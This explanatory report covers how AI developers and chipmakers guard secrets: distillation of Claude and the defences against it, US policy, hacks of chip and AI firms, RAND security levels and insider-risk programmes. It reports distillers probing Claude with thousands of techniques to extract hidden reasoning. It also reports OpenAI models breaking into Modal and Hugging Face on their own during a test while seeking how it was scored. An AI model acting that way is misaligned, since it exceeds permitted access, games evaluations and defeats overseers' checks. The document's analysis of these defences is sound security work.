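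Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, since they trained their models on text from the internet, often without permission, and now face copyright suits over it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fake accounts to get around access restrictions, and that American courts can hold American developers responsible for infringement.

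The reply justifies treating the fraud differently. It is a weaker defence of the broader idea that nobody may learn from a competitor's output, because developers have relied heavily on other people's writing and have argued that they were entitled to. An author whose book was used for training might also see little difference between a scraper that ignored a website's terms and a customer who ignored Anthropic's.

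Chinese developers also release some of their models openly. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged building a product on an open Moonshot model. Moonshot had released the model for others to use, so this differs from using fake accounts. But if Moonshot did train its models on Claude's answers, American customers are getting some of the benefit.

Governments also have a safety argument for preventing this copying. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and says that a model distilled from Claude can gain dangerous abilities without learning to refuse. That danger would exist whether or not a court called the copying theft. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument, because the measures it recommends would restrain its competitors.

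### Making models harder to copy

Anthropic's first defence was to look for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. Distillation is difficult to spot because it is small compared with the immense volume of ordinary use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, compared the task to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Proxy services also replace the accounts they lose. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together. It also asks some customers to prove their identity if it sees signs that they are reselling access or working from a country where it does not offer Claude.

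Developers also hide their models' reasoning, which makes the best training material. Anthropic gives customers a summary and keeps the full version encrypted. Distillers responded by trying to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. One company tested more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic closed off one common method for new accounts. According to its *Preserved thinking*, customers covered by the change can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation and then have Claude continue from its old reasoning. On Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the change applies to every account that connects its own software to Claude. Many honest developers' programs also rewrite earlier messages, to keep long conversations manageable, and these now produce errors unless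 the developer changes them. The developer can choose to discard the old reasoning instead, but Claude may then use many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's equivalent figure for reasoning alone, 10 to 100 times less than before. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so its figures would also improve if distillers got better at hiding their extraction.

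The system also blocks some legitimate requests by mistake. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false alarm rate below 0.1% and adds that Anthropic may still charge for these requests. If the rate refers to legitimate requests, the system could wrongly block up to 1,000 in every million.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is less useful. This could be effective, since a distiller would have to work out which answers were bad. But an honest customer flagged by mistake would be worse off than if they had received an error message, because they would have no way of knowing that the answer was unreliable.

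One company's defences can also push distillers towards another's models. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract Claude Fable's hacking skills, then gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because their safeguards were weaker. Developers could respond faster if they told each other about suspicious accounts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but uncertainty about competition law has limited how much they share. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission confirm that such narrow sharing is legal, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014.

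### The memorandum and the bill

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. The administration promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop defensive practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable, but the memorandum imposed no penalties. The next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, Trump signed a directive on military AI that also called for protecting advanced models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

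Kratsios conceded that distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models, though they can produce similar ones to sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). On this account, distillation threatens American companies' prices more than their technical lead, although a cheap model without safeguards could still be dangerous.

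The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would add penalties. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April, according to The Next Web and O'Brien, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The government would have 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out extraction attacks and who had supplied their fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers and then decide whether to restrict exports to them. The president could also choose to freeze their assets.

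Just Security favours leaving the choice to the president, who could use the threat of sanctions to bargain. But a president who wants good relations with Beijing could then choose not to act. Chan made a similar point in April, when Trump was preparing to visit Xi Jinping. The investigation might be the more useful part of the bill, since it would require the government to report how much distillation contributes to particular companies' models, a contribution that the September advisory only asserted. Companies that rent out computing power have complained about the likely cost of checking their customers.

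After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and receive the president's signature. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will have to introduce it again.

### Delays at Chinese developers

The first reports that the defences were slowing anyone down came in November 2026. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay.

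American chip restrictions make the effect harder to isolate. On 19 November a new Commerce Department rule began to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The rule came too late to explain much of the delay to a model due that month, but the same person said it could push the model's release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule could also delay Moonshot, which expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

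The only remaining evidence that anti-distillation measures have slowed development is an anonymous account of one late model. That model has roughly 3 trillion weights, about four times as many as the existing model on which Z.AI based GLM-5.4, the version it released in late November. Training a model of that size could run late for many reasons.

Restrictions on processors and on access to American models probably reinforce each other. Distillation lets a company with few processors benefit from computing that an American developer has already paid for, so losing access to American models hurts most when processors are scarce. A shortage of processors also limits distillation, because a company needs processors to train on the answers it has collected.

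## Network break-ins and the security standards meant to stop them

Hackers who get into an AI company's network may be able to copy its model, along with the documents, code and messages that explain how its staff built it. A competitor that distils the model gets only an imitation. Hackers do not need an accomplice inside the company, although many break-ins start with an employee's password.

### Chimera in Taiwan and the Netherlands

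In 2018 and 2019, hackers broke into several companies in the Hsinchu Science Park, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry. CyCraft, a Taiwanese security firm, said the hackers had targeted more than seven chip companies, but did not name them. Its investigators analysed more than 30,000 computers and concluded from the similar methods that one group was responsible, which they called Chimera.

CyCraft's *Chimera APT Threat Report* describes two of the cases in detail. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled group that stays in a network for a long time.) In one, the hackers logged in through the company's remote-access service with a valid password, probably taken from an earlier data breach. They moved to a server and copied the database of employees' scrambled passwords to crack elsewhere. They then installed a "skeleton key", a program that made the login server accept a master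 password for any account. Employees had no reason to notice, because their own passwords still worked. Restarting the server would have removed the program, but companies rarely restart such servers.

The hackers used a slightly altered copy of a common archiving program, disguised as harmless software such as a Java update, to compress the files they wanted. They controlled the operation from Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so their traffic was hard to distinguish from ordinary business traffic.

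CyCraft was already monitoring this company and caught the intrusion quickly, after it had spread to 15 computers. At the other company, the hackers went unnoticed for more than a year, from October 2018 to November 2019, until staff upgrading the network saw something suspicious. The names of the stolen files suggest they included chip documents, product plans and source code. The names indicate what the hackers were looking for, but not how much a competitor could have learned from the files.

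CyCraft suspected that Chimera was based in China because its techniques resembled those in earlier attacks. This evidence is fairly weak, since hackers copy each other and Chimera built much of its software from publicly available tools. It also does not show who Chimera was working for, and CyCraft thought the client could have been a competitor or a country.

The evidence is stronger for NXP, the Dutch chipmaker. According to IO+'s *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years-long grip on Dutch chip giant*, findings by the Dutch intelligence service AIVD link the hackers to China. Chimera was in NXP's network from late 2017 to early 2020 and reportedly took chip designs, though the full extent of the theft is not public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) adds that the hackers monitored employees' communications. As in Taiwan, they started with passwords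 from earlier data leaks. The NXP intrusion came to light only because hackers had also broken into the Dutch airline Transavia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*.

NXP told investors that the theft had caused no material damage. This may be true of its finances, but a competitor could have learned a lot from the designs without noticeably reducing NXP's sales. The company did get better at detection. It found and closed another data breach, in September 2023, within three days.

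### Phishing in 2025

Hackers without a stolen password can try phishing, which means tricking someone into opening a malicious file or logging in on a fake page. Three groups did this to people in and around Taiwan's chip industry between March and June 2025, according to *Phish and Chips*, a report by the American email-security company Proofpoint.

One group posed as a graduate of National Taiwan University looking for an engineering job. It wrote to chip companies' personnel departments from hijacked university accounts, attaching a CV that installed software to let the hackers control the computer remotely. Another group pretended to be an investment firm and wrote to bank analysts who covered Taiwanese chip companies, presumably because analysts hear about the companies' plans. A third sent fake security warnings that linked to a page designed to steal passwords.

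Proofpoint described all three groups as sponsored by the Chinese state. The job-seeker's emails delivered a program that Proofpoint had previously seen only from APT41, a Chinese state-backed group. But other parts of the attack were unlike APT41's usual methods, so Proofpoint treated the senders as a separate group. A server linked to the fake investment firm had a digital certificate that earlier Chinese espionage operations had used. Chinese groups share tools, so this kind of evidence can link an attack to Chinese espionage in general more reliably than to a particular agency. Proofpoint reported whom the hackers had targeted, but not whether they had stolen anything.

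### Break-ins at AI companies

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, citing two unnamed people (Reuters, *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports*). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public. Fortune (2024) reported that the company did not alert the FBI, and that the hacker did not appear to have ties to a foreign government.

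OpenAI had not confirmed the breach when ITPro published *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, which reported that the hacker was not thought to have obtained any algorithms. The hacker may still have learned something valuable, because an employee can explain how an algorithm works in a forum post without including its code.

Hackers have also attacked AI companies' suppliers. Fireworks AI, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, had two break-ins in October 2026. In the first, the thieves took billing information and the digital keys that people and programs use to log in. Investigators hired by Fireworks blamed a well-known criminal group seeking money (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). In the second, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines,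 got into the machines from there, and took datasets and other AI data. The software company Notion, which used Fireworks, then had to tell some of its customers that the breaches had affected them.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. The models had already got into a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). They were taking a cybersecurity test, and the evaluator METR found in August that they had mainly been looking for information about how the test was scored. A spy could direct a model with the same skills at a developer's secrets, although this break-in was not espionage,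 since nobody had ordered it.

None of these reports describes hackers stealing a leading developer's weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) counts one case, and arguably two, in which someone who apparently had legitimate access leaked one of the most capable models of its time. The models belonged to Meta and the French developer Mistral. The lack of a publicly confirmed break-in is only weak evidence that none has happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the attacks by well-resourced states they knew of had never become public.

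### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report covers how to keep such attackers away from a model's weights. It defines five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind an operation, and matches each class with a level of security. RAND's July 2026 report, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, extends this framework to algorithmic insights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it adds for weights | What it adds for insights |
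| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access controls and standard commercial security software | Private test versions of models, intrusion detection |
| 2 | A capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, a log of every sensitive action | Sharing only with teams that need the information, encrypted devices |
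| 3 | Ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence | Formal compartments, no personal devices or removable drives |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Hardware limits on outbound data, encryption even while processors are using the weights, four layers | Encryption between compartments, shielded and soundproof rooms |
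| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and a state's resources | Storage cut off from all outside networks, eight layers | Nobody working in more than one top compartment, separate suppliers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Higher levels require more layers of defence because the most capable states are likely to have several zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. A hacker with one zero-day may get through a single defence, but has to find another way through the next if the two are independent.

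RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting software flaws, bribing employees, planting a job candidate and forcing an armed entry. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND judged eight of the 38 feasible only for the two most capable classes of attacker, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them. Defences against one kind of attack also do little against another. Guarding a server well does not protect the weights if someone has left a second copy on an unguarded one.

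The 2026 report lists 44 ways to steal insights, most carried over from the earlier list. Six are specific to insights, including getting an employee to talk, recruiting a former employee and looking over someone's shoulder. The experts rated several of the 44 as feasible even for amateurs, because these methods depend less on the attacker's skill than on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

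The frameworks do not specify which level a company should choose. A company that thinks thieves are more likely to want the finished model might decide that its weights need level 4 and its insights only level 2.

### Compartments and their cost

Most staff can use a model without having its weights, but researchers need to know the insights to do their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation their main principle, which means dividing information so that each person can reach only what their work requires. A thief who gets one employee's password, or recruits the employee, then gets only part of what the company knows.

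At level 2, compartmentalisation is an informal habit of not sharing sensitive research with the whole company. At level 3, the company gives each compartment a codeword and a list of authorised people, enforces the list through its login systems, and watches for information moving between compartments. At level 4, the operating system itself keeps compartments apart, so that even an administrator in one cannot open files in another. Level 5 extends the separation to people and suppliers.

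The burden on researchers is small at levels 1 and 2, where most of the measures are already good practice. At level 3 they can no longer work on their own devices or plug in a portable drive, and the company monitors staff for signs of insider risk. Level 4 affects their private lives. They may work remotely only from approved places, must follow strict rules on foreign travel and must report certain relationships. The company reviews what they publish and bars AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. It also requires them to take holidays, partly because irregularities can surface when someone else is doing their job.

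At level 5, staff cannot work remotely on protected insights, and some may have to live on site. The rule that harms research most may be the ban on working in two top compartments. If one team has a better way to choose training data and another has a better way to train on it, someone needs to know about both to find out whether they work well together. A company could put both teams in the same compartment, but a spy there would then get both insights.

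### What the experts agreed on

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 31 or 32 specialists (the report gives both numbers) from AI companies, government and the security industry. The specialists rated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, and RAND combined their answers into a rough average. The report mostly included methods that attackers had already used successfully. For the 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They compared the experts' ratings of attacks and defences to find security levels that were too weak or too strong, then adjusted those levels.

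Both groups of experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and about the danger from insiders, but they were divided over the higher levels. In 2024 some experts thought RAND's level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some said weights could not be secure unless a company brought the number of people who had access down to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. In the later study, experts from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly thought them essential.

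The agreement on basic measures can help a company decide what to do first. But neither study tested whether a company at a given level stops the attackers it is supposed to. At the top levels, the experts also disagreed on what to build.

AI may also have made the attacker classes out of date. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into its hardest simulated company network unaided for a median cost of $168, although the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. That cost is well within the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur attacker. An amateur would still need a model without safeguards, and a real company may have people watching its network, but budget is no longer a good guide to an attacker's skill.

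### Limits on outbound data

RAND's experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some considered this extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others said it was ineffective and would badly hamper legitimate use.

Such a limit works because models are large. The time it takes to send a file, in seconds, is

$$t = \frac{8S}{B}$$

where *S* is the size of the file in bytes and *B* is the limit in bits per second. (A byte is eight bits.) A one-terabyte file takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, at 10 megabits per second. At 1 megabit per second it takes about three months. The company has that long to notice the intrusion, and the model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. If the limit is built into hardware, it still applies after a hacker has taken over all the software.

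A thief can speed this up by shrinking the file. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, but a model often still works fairly well with four. That would cut the nine days to a little over two.

The limit also has to allow the model's legitimate output. If a token takes about four bytes, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for many research teams. But a public chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second for each of a million simultaneous users needs 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that rate a thief could copy a terabyte in less than an hour and a half. The developer could divide its users among many sites with separate limits, but a thief who controlled several sites could take a different part of the file from each. The experts may therefore have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind.

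No practical limit on outgoing data rates protects research insights. At 1 megabit per second, a 200-character sentence takes less than 2 milliseconds to send, and 50,000 lines of code take about 16 seconds. Limits this loose do not stop distillation either.

### A draft standard for level 5

RAND wrote in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI developers, wants to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 it produced a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. The draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that a developer could then switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to.

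Under the draft, the developer does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. This network contains "weight enclaves", smaller areas that hold the weights and run only code the developer has tested and approved. Researchers outside an enclave can send requests to the model and get answers back, but hardware limits how much data can leave. The draft does not set a figure, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker. It also bans phones, cameras and wireless devices from the secure areas and requires people to work there in pairs.

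Each enclave has to be in a single building, and any transfer above the limit has to travel on an encrypted disk. This would be a serious problem for developers who train one model across several data centres, because the centres have to exchange large amounts of data throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying disks between sites once a day for some kinds of training, but they concede that training across sites may be infeasible.

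A developer also could not use this network to serve the public. The draft is mainly meant for a company that has almost automated its own AI research and gains more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

Some of the necessary technology does not exist yet. The draft calls for AI processors that protect the weights even if a hacker controls the host computer. Nvidia's Blackwell processors rely partly on the host's main processor for protection, and commercial designs generally do not try to resist someone with physical access to the chip. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether long-distance links can be secure against a leading state, and whether companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help.

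In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, writes that full-scale level 5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo proposes that the American government own them and that companies help run them. The government would begin with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. Starting with pilots seems sensible because they could show how much the restrictions slow researchers down before anyone pays for full-scale facilities.

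### Standards that auditors already check

RAND did not design its levels as a certification scheme. Companies that need to show customers they are secure use more general standards.

| Standard | Who has to comply | What an assessment checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST SP 800-171 | Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified American government information, if their contract requires it | Whether the company meets a fixed list of requirements, such as access control and incident response |
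| CMMC | American defence contractors, at a level set by the contract | Whether the company really meets the NIST requirements; depending on the level, the company, an outside assessor or the government checks |
| ISO 27001 | Nobody by law, but customers often ask for it | Whether the company identifies its risks, chooses controls for them and keeps the system working |
| SEMI E187 | Suppliers of chipmaking machines, if the buyer requires it | Whether a machine has a supported operating system, protection against malware and security logs |

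The two American government standards are the most specific about what a company has to do, and RAND includes both in its third security level for model weights. But they are meant to protect the government's information. A chip designer or AI developer with a defence contract can keep that information on a separate part of its network and have only that part assessed, which leaves its own trade secrets outside the assessment.

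ISO 27001 can cover trade secrets, but the company decides which parts of its business to include and, within limits, which controls to use. Two certified companies can therefore have very different defences. The certificate is evidence that a company manages security systematically, but not that it could keep out any particular attacker.

SEMI E187 addresses the spread of malware among factory machines. Chipmakers often cut their production machines off from other networks, but malware that gets in can spread quickly. In 2018 the WannaCry malware stopped some of TSMC's plants for a day and did $256 million of damage. Checking machines before they arrive makes such an outbreak less likely. These checks would not have kept Chimera out, because the group took its files from ordinary company computers. CyCraft thought chip companies had put too much emphasis on factory equipment compared with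 office systems.

### What AI developers promise

Leading developers' public commitments in 2025 fell well short of level 5. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level is not meant to stop organised criminals or insiders. OpenAI's published plan did not commit it to any specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic went further in one respect when it said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outbound data from the systems that hold its weights. All these statements are more than a year old, and the companies may since have done more than they promised.

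Nevo gives two reasons why developers spend too little on security. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals a dangerous model, and a company that slows its research to improve security may fall behind competitors that do not. A security requirement for all American developers would largely solve the second problem among them, but they would still compete with companies abroad.

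## Insider-risk programmes: watching staff who have legitimate access

RAND's lower security levels mostly keep unauthorised people off the network. They do much less to stop theft by an engineer who needs a secret document for work. Access controls limit who can open a file, but anyone who can open it can also copy, photograph or remember it. TechTarget's *Insider threats* points out that theft is even harder to spot when the thief created the material. Companies therefore also use insider-risk programmes to monitor what authorised people do with their access.

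### The parts of a programme

Much of the guidance for companies comes from CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected more than 3,000 insider incidents. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) sets out CERT's 22 recommended practices. A 2011 executive order requires every American federal agency that handles classified information to run an insider-risk programme, and the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains the 26 minimum standards the agencies must meet. Defence contractors have similar duties. An AI developer or chipmaker without classified work can decide whether to run a programme, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not call for a formal one below their level 3.

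A programme starts with an inventory of what the company most needs to protect, who has access to each item and how they got it. Departments tend to rate their own assets as the most critical, so CERT advises comparing all assets on the same measures. A chipmaker can list its process recipes fairly completely, but an AI developer will have more trouble because its algorithmic insights are scattered.

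Under the principle of least privilege, people get only the access their current job requires and lose it when they change roles. CERT describes a strict version for copying files to portable drives. An employee lists the files and the reason for copying them, a manager and the owner of the data both approve, and someone else makes the copy. This would be impractical for everyday work but is reasonable for taking files off a restricted network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of a newer problem, which is that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show employees material they could not open themselves.

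The company also logs who did what, when and on which computer. CERT lists 40 useful sources of data, including printer logs, badge records, travel reports and performance reviews. On classified networks, federal agencies must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens and read the full text of emails and chats. Software then compares each person's activity with what is normal for that person or role and flags anything unusual, such as the steady page-turning that reportedly triggers TSMC's alarms.

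A joint team handles the alerts, because no single department has all the facts. Security staff can see the downloads, the personnel department knows who has resigned, and lawyers know what the company is legally allowed to look at. According to CERT, programmes work best when they report directly to the head of the organisation. Those run by personnel departments became too focused on managing people, and those run by IT departments too focused on software.

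When someone leaves, the company closes their accounts, changes any shared passwords they knew, collects their equipment and reminds them of their confidentiality agreement. It should also tell colleagues, who might otherwise keep discussing secret work with them. Staff also need a confidential way to report concerns, because they may notice things that logs don't record. Across CERT's incidents of all types, data left on paper in 80 cases and by word of mouth in 42, compared with 141 by email.

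### From log entry to interview

One of CERT's cases involved a research chemist who had accepted a job at another company. In the four months before he left, he opened more than 15,000 PDF files and 20,000 abstracts on his employer's servers. The employer noticed only after he resigned. It found that he had downloaded 15 times as much as the next heaviest user, and that the material was unrelated to his research. His new employer seized his laptop and handed it over, and a court sentenced him to between one and two years in prison.

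With a good programme, the case might have gone differently. Each time the chemist opened a file, the server would have recorded his name, the document, the time and the computer. No single entry would have been suspicious, since he was allowed to use the library. But the monitoring software would have added up the entries, found that his total was several times that of other chemists, and sent an alert.

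An analyst first looks for ordinary explanations. The chemist may have joined a new project, or a backup program may be running under his name. Someone may also have stolen his password. Badge records can help check this by showing whether he was in the building. The analyst then compares the documents with the chemist's work. If they don't match, the team opens a preliminary inquiry under rules that the company's lawyers have approved.

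The team now asks the personnel department whether the chemist has resigned or been in a dispute, and searches for signs that the files went to a printer, a portable drive or a private email account. CERT advises requesting the logs of a whole department and picking out the relevant person's afterwards, so that the request doesn't alert a thief or circulate an innocent employee's name.

The team interviews him only after that. It can start by asking what he has been working on and why he needed the documents. His manager may have asked him to survey old research, which the manager can confirm. If his account does not hold up, the company can suspend his access, recover the copies and decide whether to sue or go to the police. Ding's answers satisfied Google's investigator at first, so plausible answers are a poor reason to stop searching the logs.

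The team should record how it resolved the alert even if it found nothing. Federal agencies have to do this, and they pass suspected espionage to the FBI.

### When people steal, and how well software notices

CERT's best-known finding is that many insiders who steal intellectual property take at least some of it within the 30 days before they leave. The Software Engineering Institute (2011), the part of Carnegie Mellon that runs CERT, based this finding on 86 cases. The institute therefore proposed extra monitoring of departing staff (Software Engineering Institute, 2012). Gardner and colleagues now recommend reviewing at least 30 days of activity before and after departure, and 90 days if the company has the data.

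Reviewing what departing staff did shortly before they resigned is cheap and sensible, but it would miss someone who stole much earlier. Ding did most of his copying between eight and 19 months before he resigned, so even a 90-day review would have missed it. CERT's evidence may also exaggerate how late people steal, because it covers only people whom a court convicted or held liable, and employers look hardest at staff who are leaving.

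There is no reliable profile of the thief either. In a chapter published by InformIT, CERT's researchers say they found one distinct pattern in almost every case of computer sabotage but had less success with theft of intellectual property. *The prince of insiders*, a study of such thefts, concludes that the thieves may seem to be charming star employees and that they come to steal by several routes. It recommends looking at sequences of events, such as foreign travel, presentations and approaches to several organisations, instead of isolated anomalies. Ding's history fits that description well, but most of the events in it happened outside Google, where the company's software could not record them.

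Researchers have built many programs to detect insiders, but they can rarely test them on real companies. Employers are reluctant to publish their staff's emails, and someone would have to identify a thief's entries among millions in the logs. The public datasets are therefore mostly synthetic. As *Chimera* (2025), a paper unrelated to the hacking group of the same name, points out, researchers invented both the normal and the hostile behaviour in these datasets. A detector trained on them may learn only how their designers imagined a thief would behave.

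The standard test for insider-threat detection is CERT's dataset of simulated company logs. According to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), the dataset has little variety of behaviour and lacks the chat threads, project tickets and code-review notes that modern companies produce. An AI developer's algorithmic insights are likely to be in those records.

Newer tests also have problems. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) used the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write system logs in which 1% of messages contained signs of an insider threat. Sonnet then detected the threats more accurately than OpenAI's GPT-4o, with fewer false alarms, but it may have had an advantage because it had written the logs.

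The simulations also contain a far higher share of thieves than any real chipmaker's workforce does. One popular version of the CERT dataset has 70 malicious users among 1,000 employees, according to *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025).

### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a company has 20,000 staff, of whom ten steal secrets in a given year. Its detector flags 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else over the year. The share of flagged people who are thieves is

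$$P = \frac{nd}{nd + (N-n)f}$$

where *N* is the number of staff, *n* the number of thieves, *d* the share of thieves the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent people it flags. The detector catches nine thieves and flags about 200 innocent people, so only about 4% of its alerts are right. On a simulated workforce in which 7% are thieves, the same detector would be right 87% of the time.

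A second check helps if it is independent of the first. An analyst might check whether the files matched the person's work. If this check keeps 80% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, about seven thieves and ten innocent people remain.

| Who the company flags | Thieves | Innocent staff | Share who are thieves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone the detector picks out | 9 | 200 | 4% |
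| Those left after an independent second check | 7 | 10 | 42% |
| Those left if the second check keeps half of the false alerts | 7 | 100 | 7% |
| Detector used only on 2,000 leavers, six of them thieves | 5 | 20 | 21% |

The third row shows the effect of overlapping checks. An engineer who has just moved to an urgent project will download unfamiliar files and work odd hours, so a second alert about the hours adds little. The last row shows that resignations are useful because leavers are a smaller group with a higher share of thieves, though a company that watched only leavers would miss the other four thieves.

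These figures are optimistic, because the 1% false-alarm rate covers a whole year. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of staff every working day would produce about 200 false alerts a day. To stay at 200 a year, it could wrongly flag each innocent employee only once in 25,000 working days, on average.

An alert alone therefore justifies only another look at the records. Even after a good second check, most of the people still under suspicion are innocent. The company should not suspend them or tell their managers they may be spies, and it should search for evidence that clears them as seriously as for evidence against them. If someone seems about to leave with valuable files, the company can temporarily restrict access to those files without accusing anyone. Gardner and colleagues warn that an accusation can ruin a career and that people never quite forget it, even after an inquiry clears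 the accused.

### Privacy and trust

European law limits how far a company can monitor its staff. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an employer must collect personal data for a specific purpose and collect only what that purpose requires. It cannot feed performance reviews or travel records into a detection system just because they might be useful. Staff can ask to see their data and correct it, which makes it harder to keep an inquiry secret. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the employer had not warned him about the extent of the monitoring. In Germany, works councils have a say before a company installs technology that can monitor staff. American private employers have more freedom to monitor their own systems, so a multinational may need different programmes in different countries.

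Monitoring can also make the problem worse. Gardner and colleagues say that staff who think the programme exists to catch them may hide what they do and stop reporting concerns about colleagues. Managers may be tempted to use the data to check who is working hard. A company could reduce these fears by telling staff what it collects, forbidding uses unrelated to insider risk and having someone outside the team review the analysts' searches.

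CERT also recommends treating employees well. It cites research in which engaged employees misbehaved less. This is a correlation, and employees who resent their employer for other reasons are probably also less engaged. The advice matters most for companies whose staff can easily find work elsewhere. If heavy surveillance drives an AI researcher to a competitor, the company loses some of the know-how it was trying to protect.

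### Suspicion by ancestry

Many governments and companies worry most about China, which can easily lead them to suspect Chinese staff. In 2021, Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that a security unit at the US Commerce Department had targeted offices with many Asian American employees. The unit had earlier investigated Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist born in China. Prosecutors charged her in 2014 and dropped the case before trial. The department closed the unit in 2021 and later agreed to pay Chen about $1.8 million.

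Ancestry is a bad predictor even on assumptions that favour using it. Suppose 2,000 of the company's 20,000 employees have family ties to one country, and they include five of the ten thieves. In that group, 99.75% are innocent, and a company that watches only this group will miss the other five thieves. In the Samsung and TSMC cases, ancestry would not have helped identify the defendants, who had much the same background as their colleagues.

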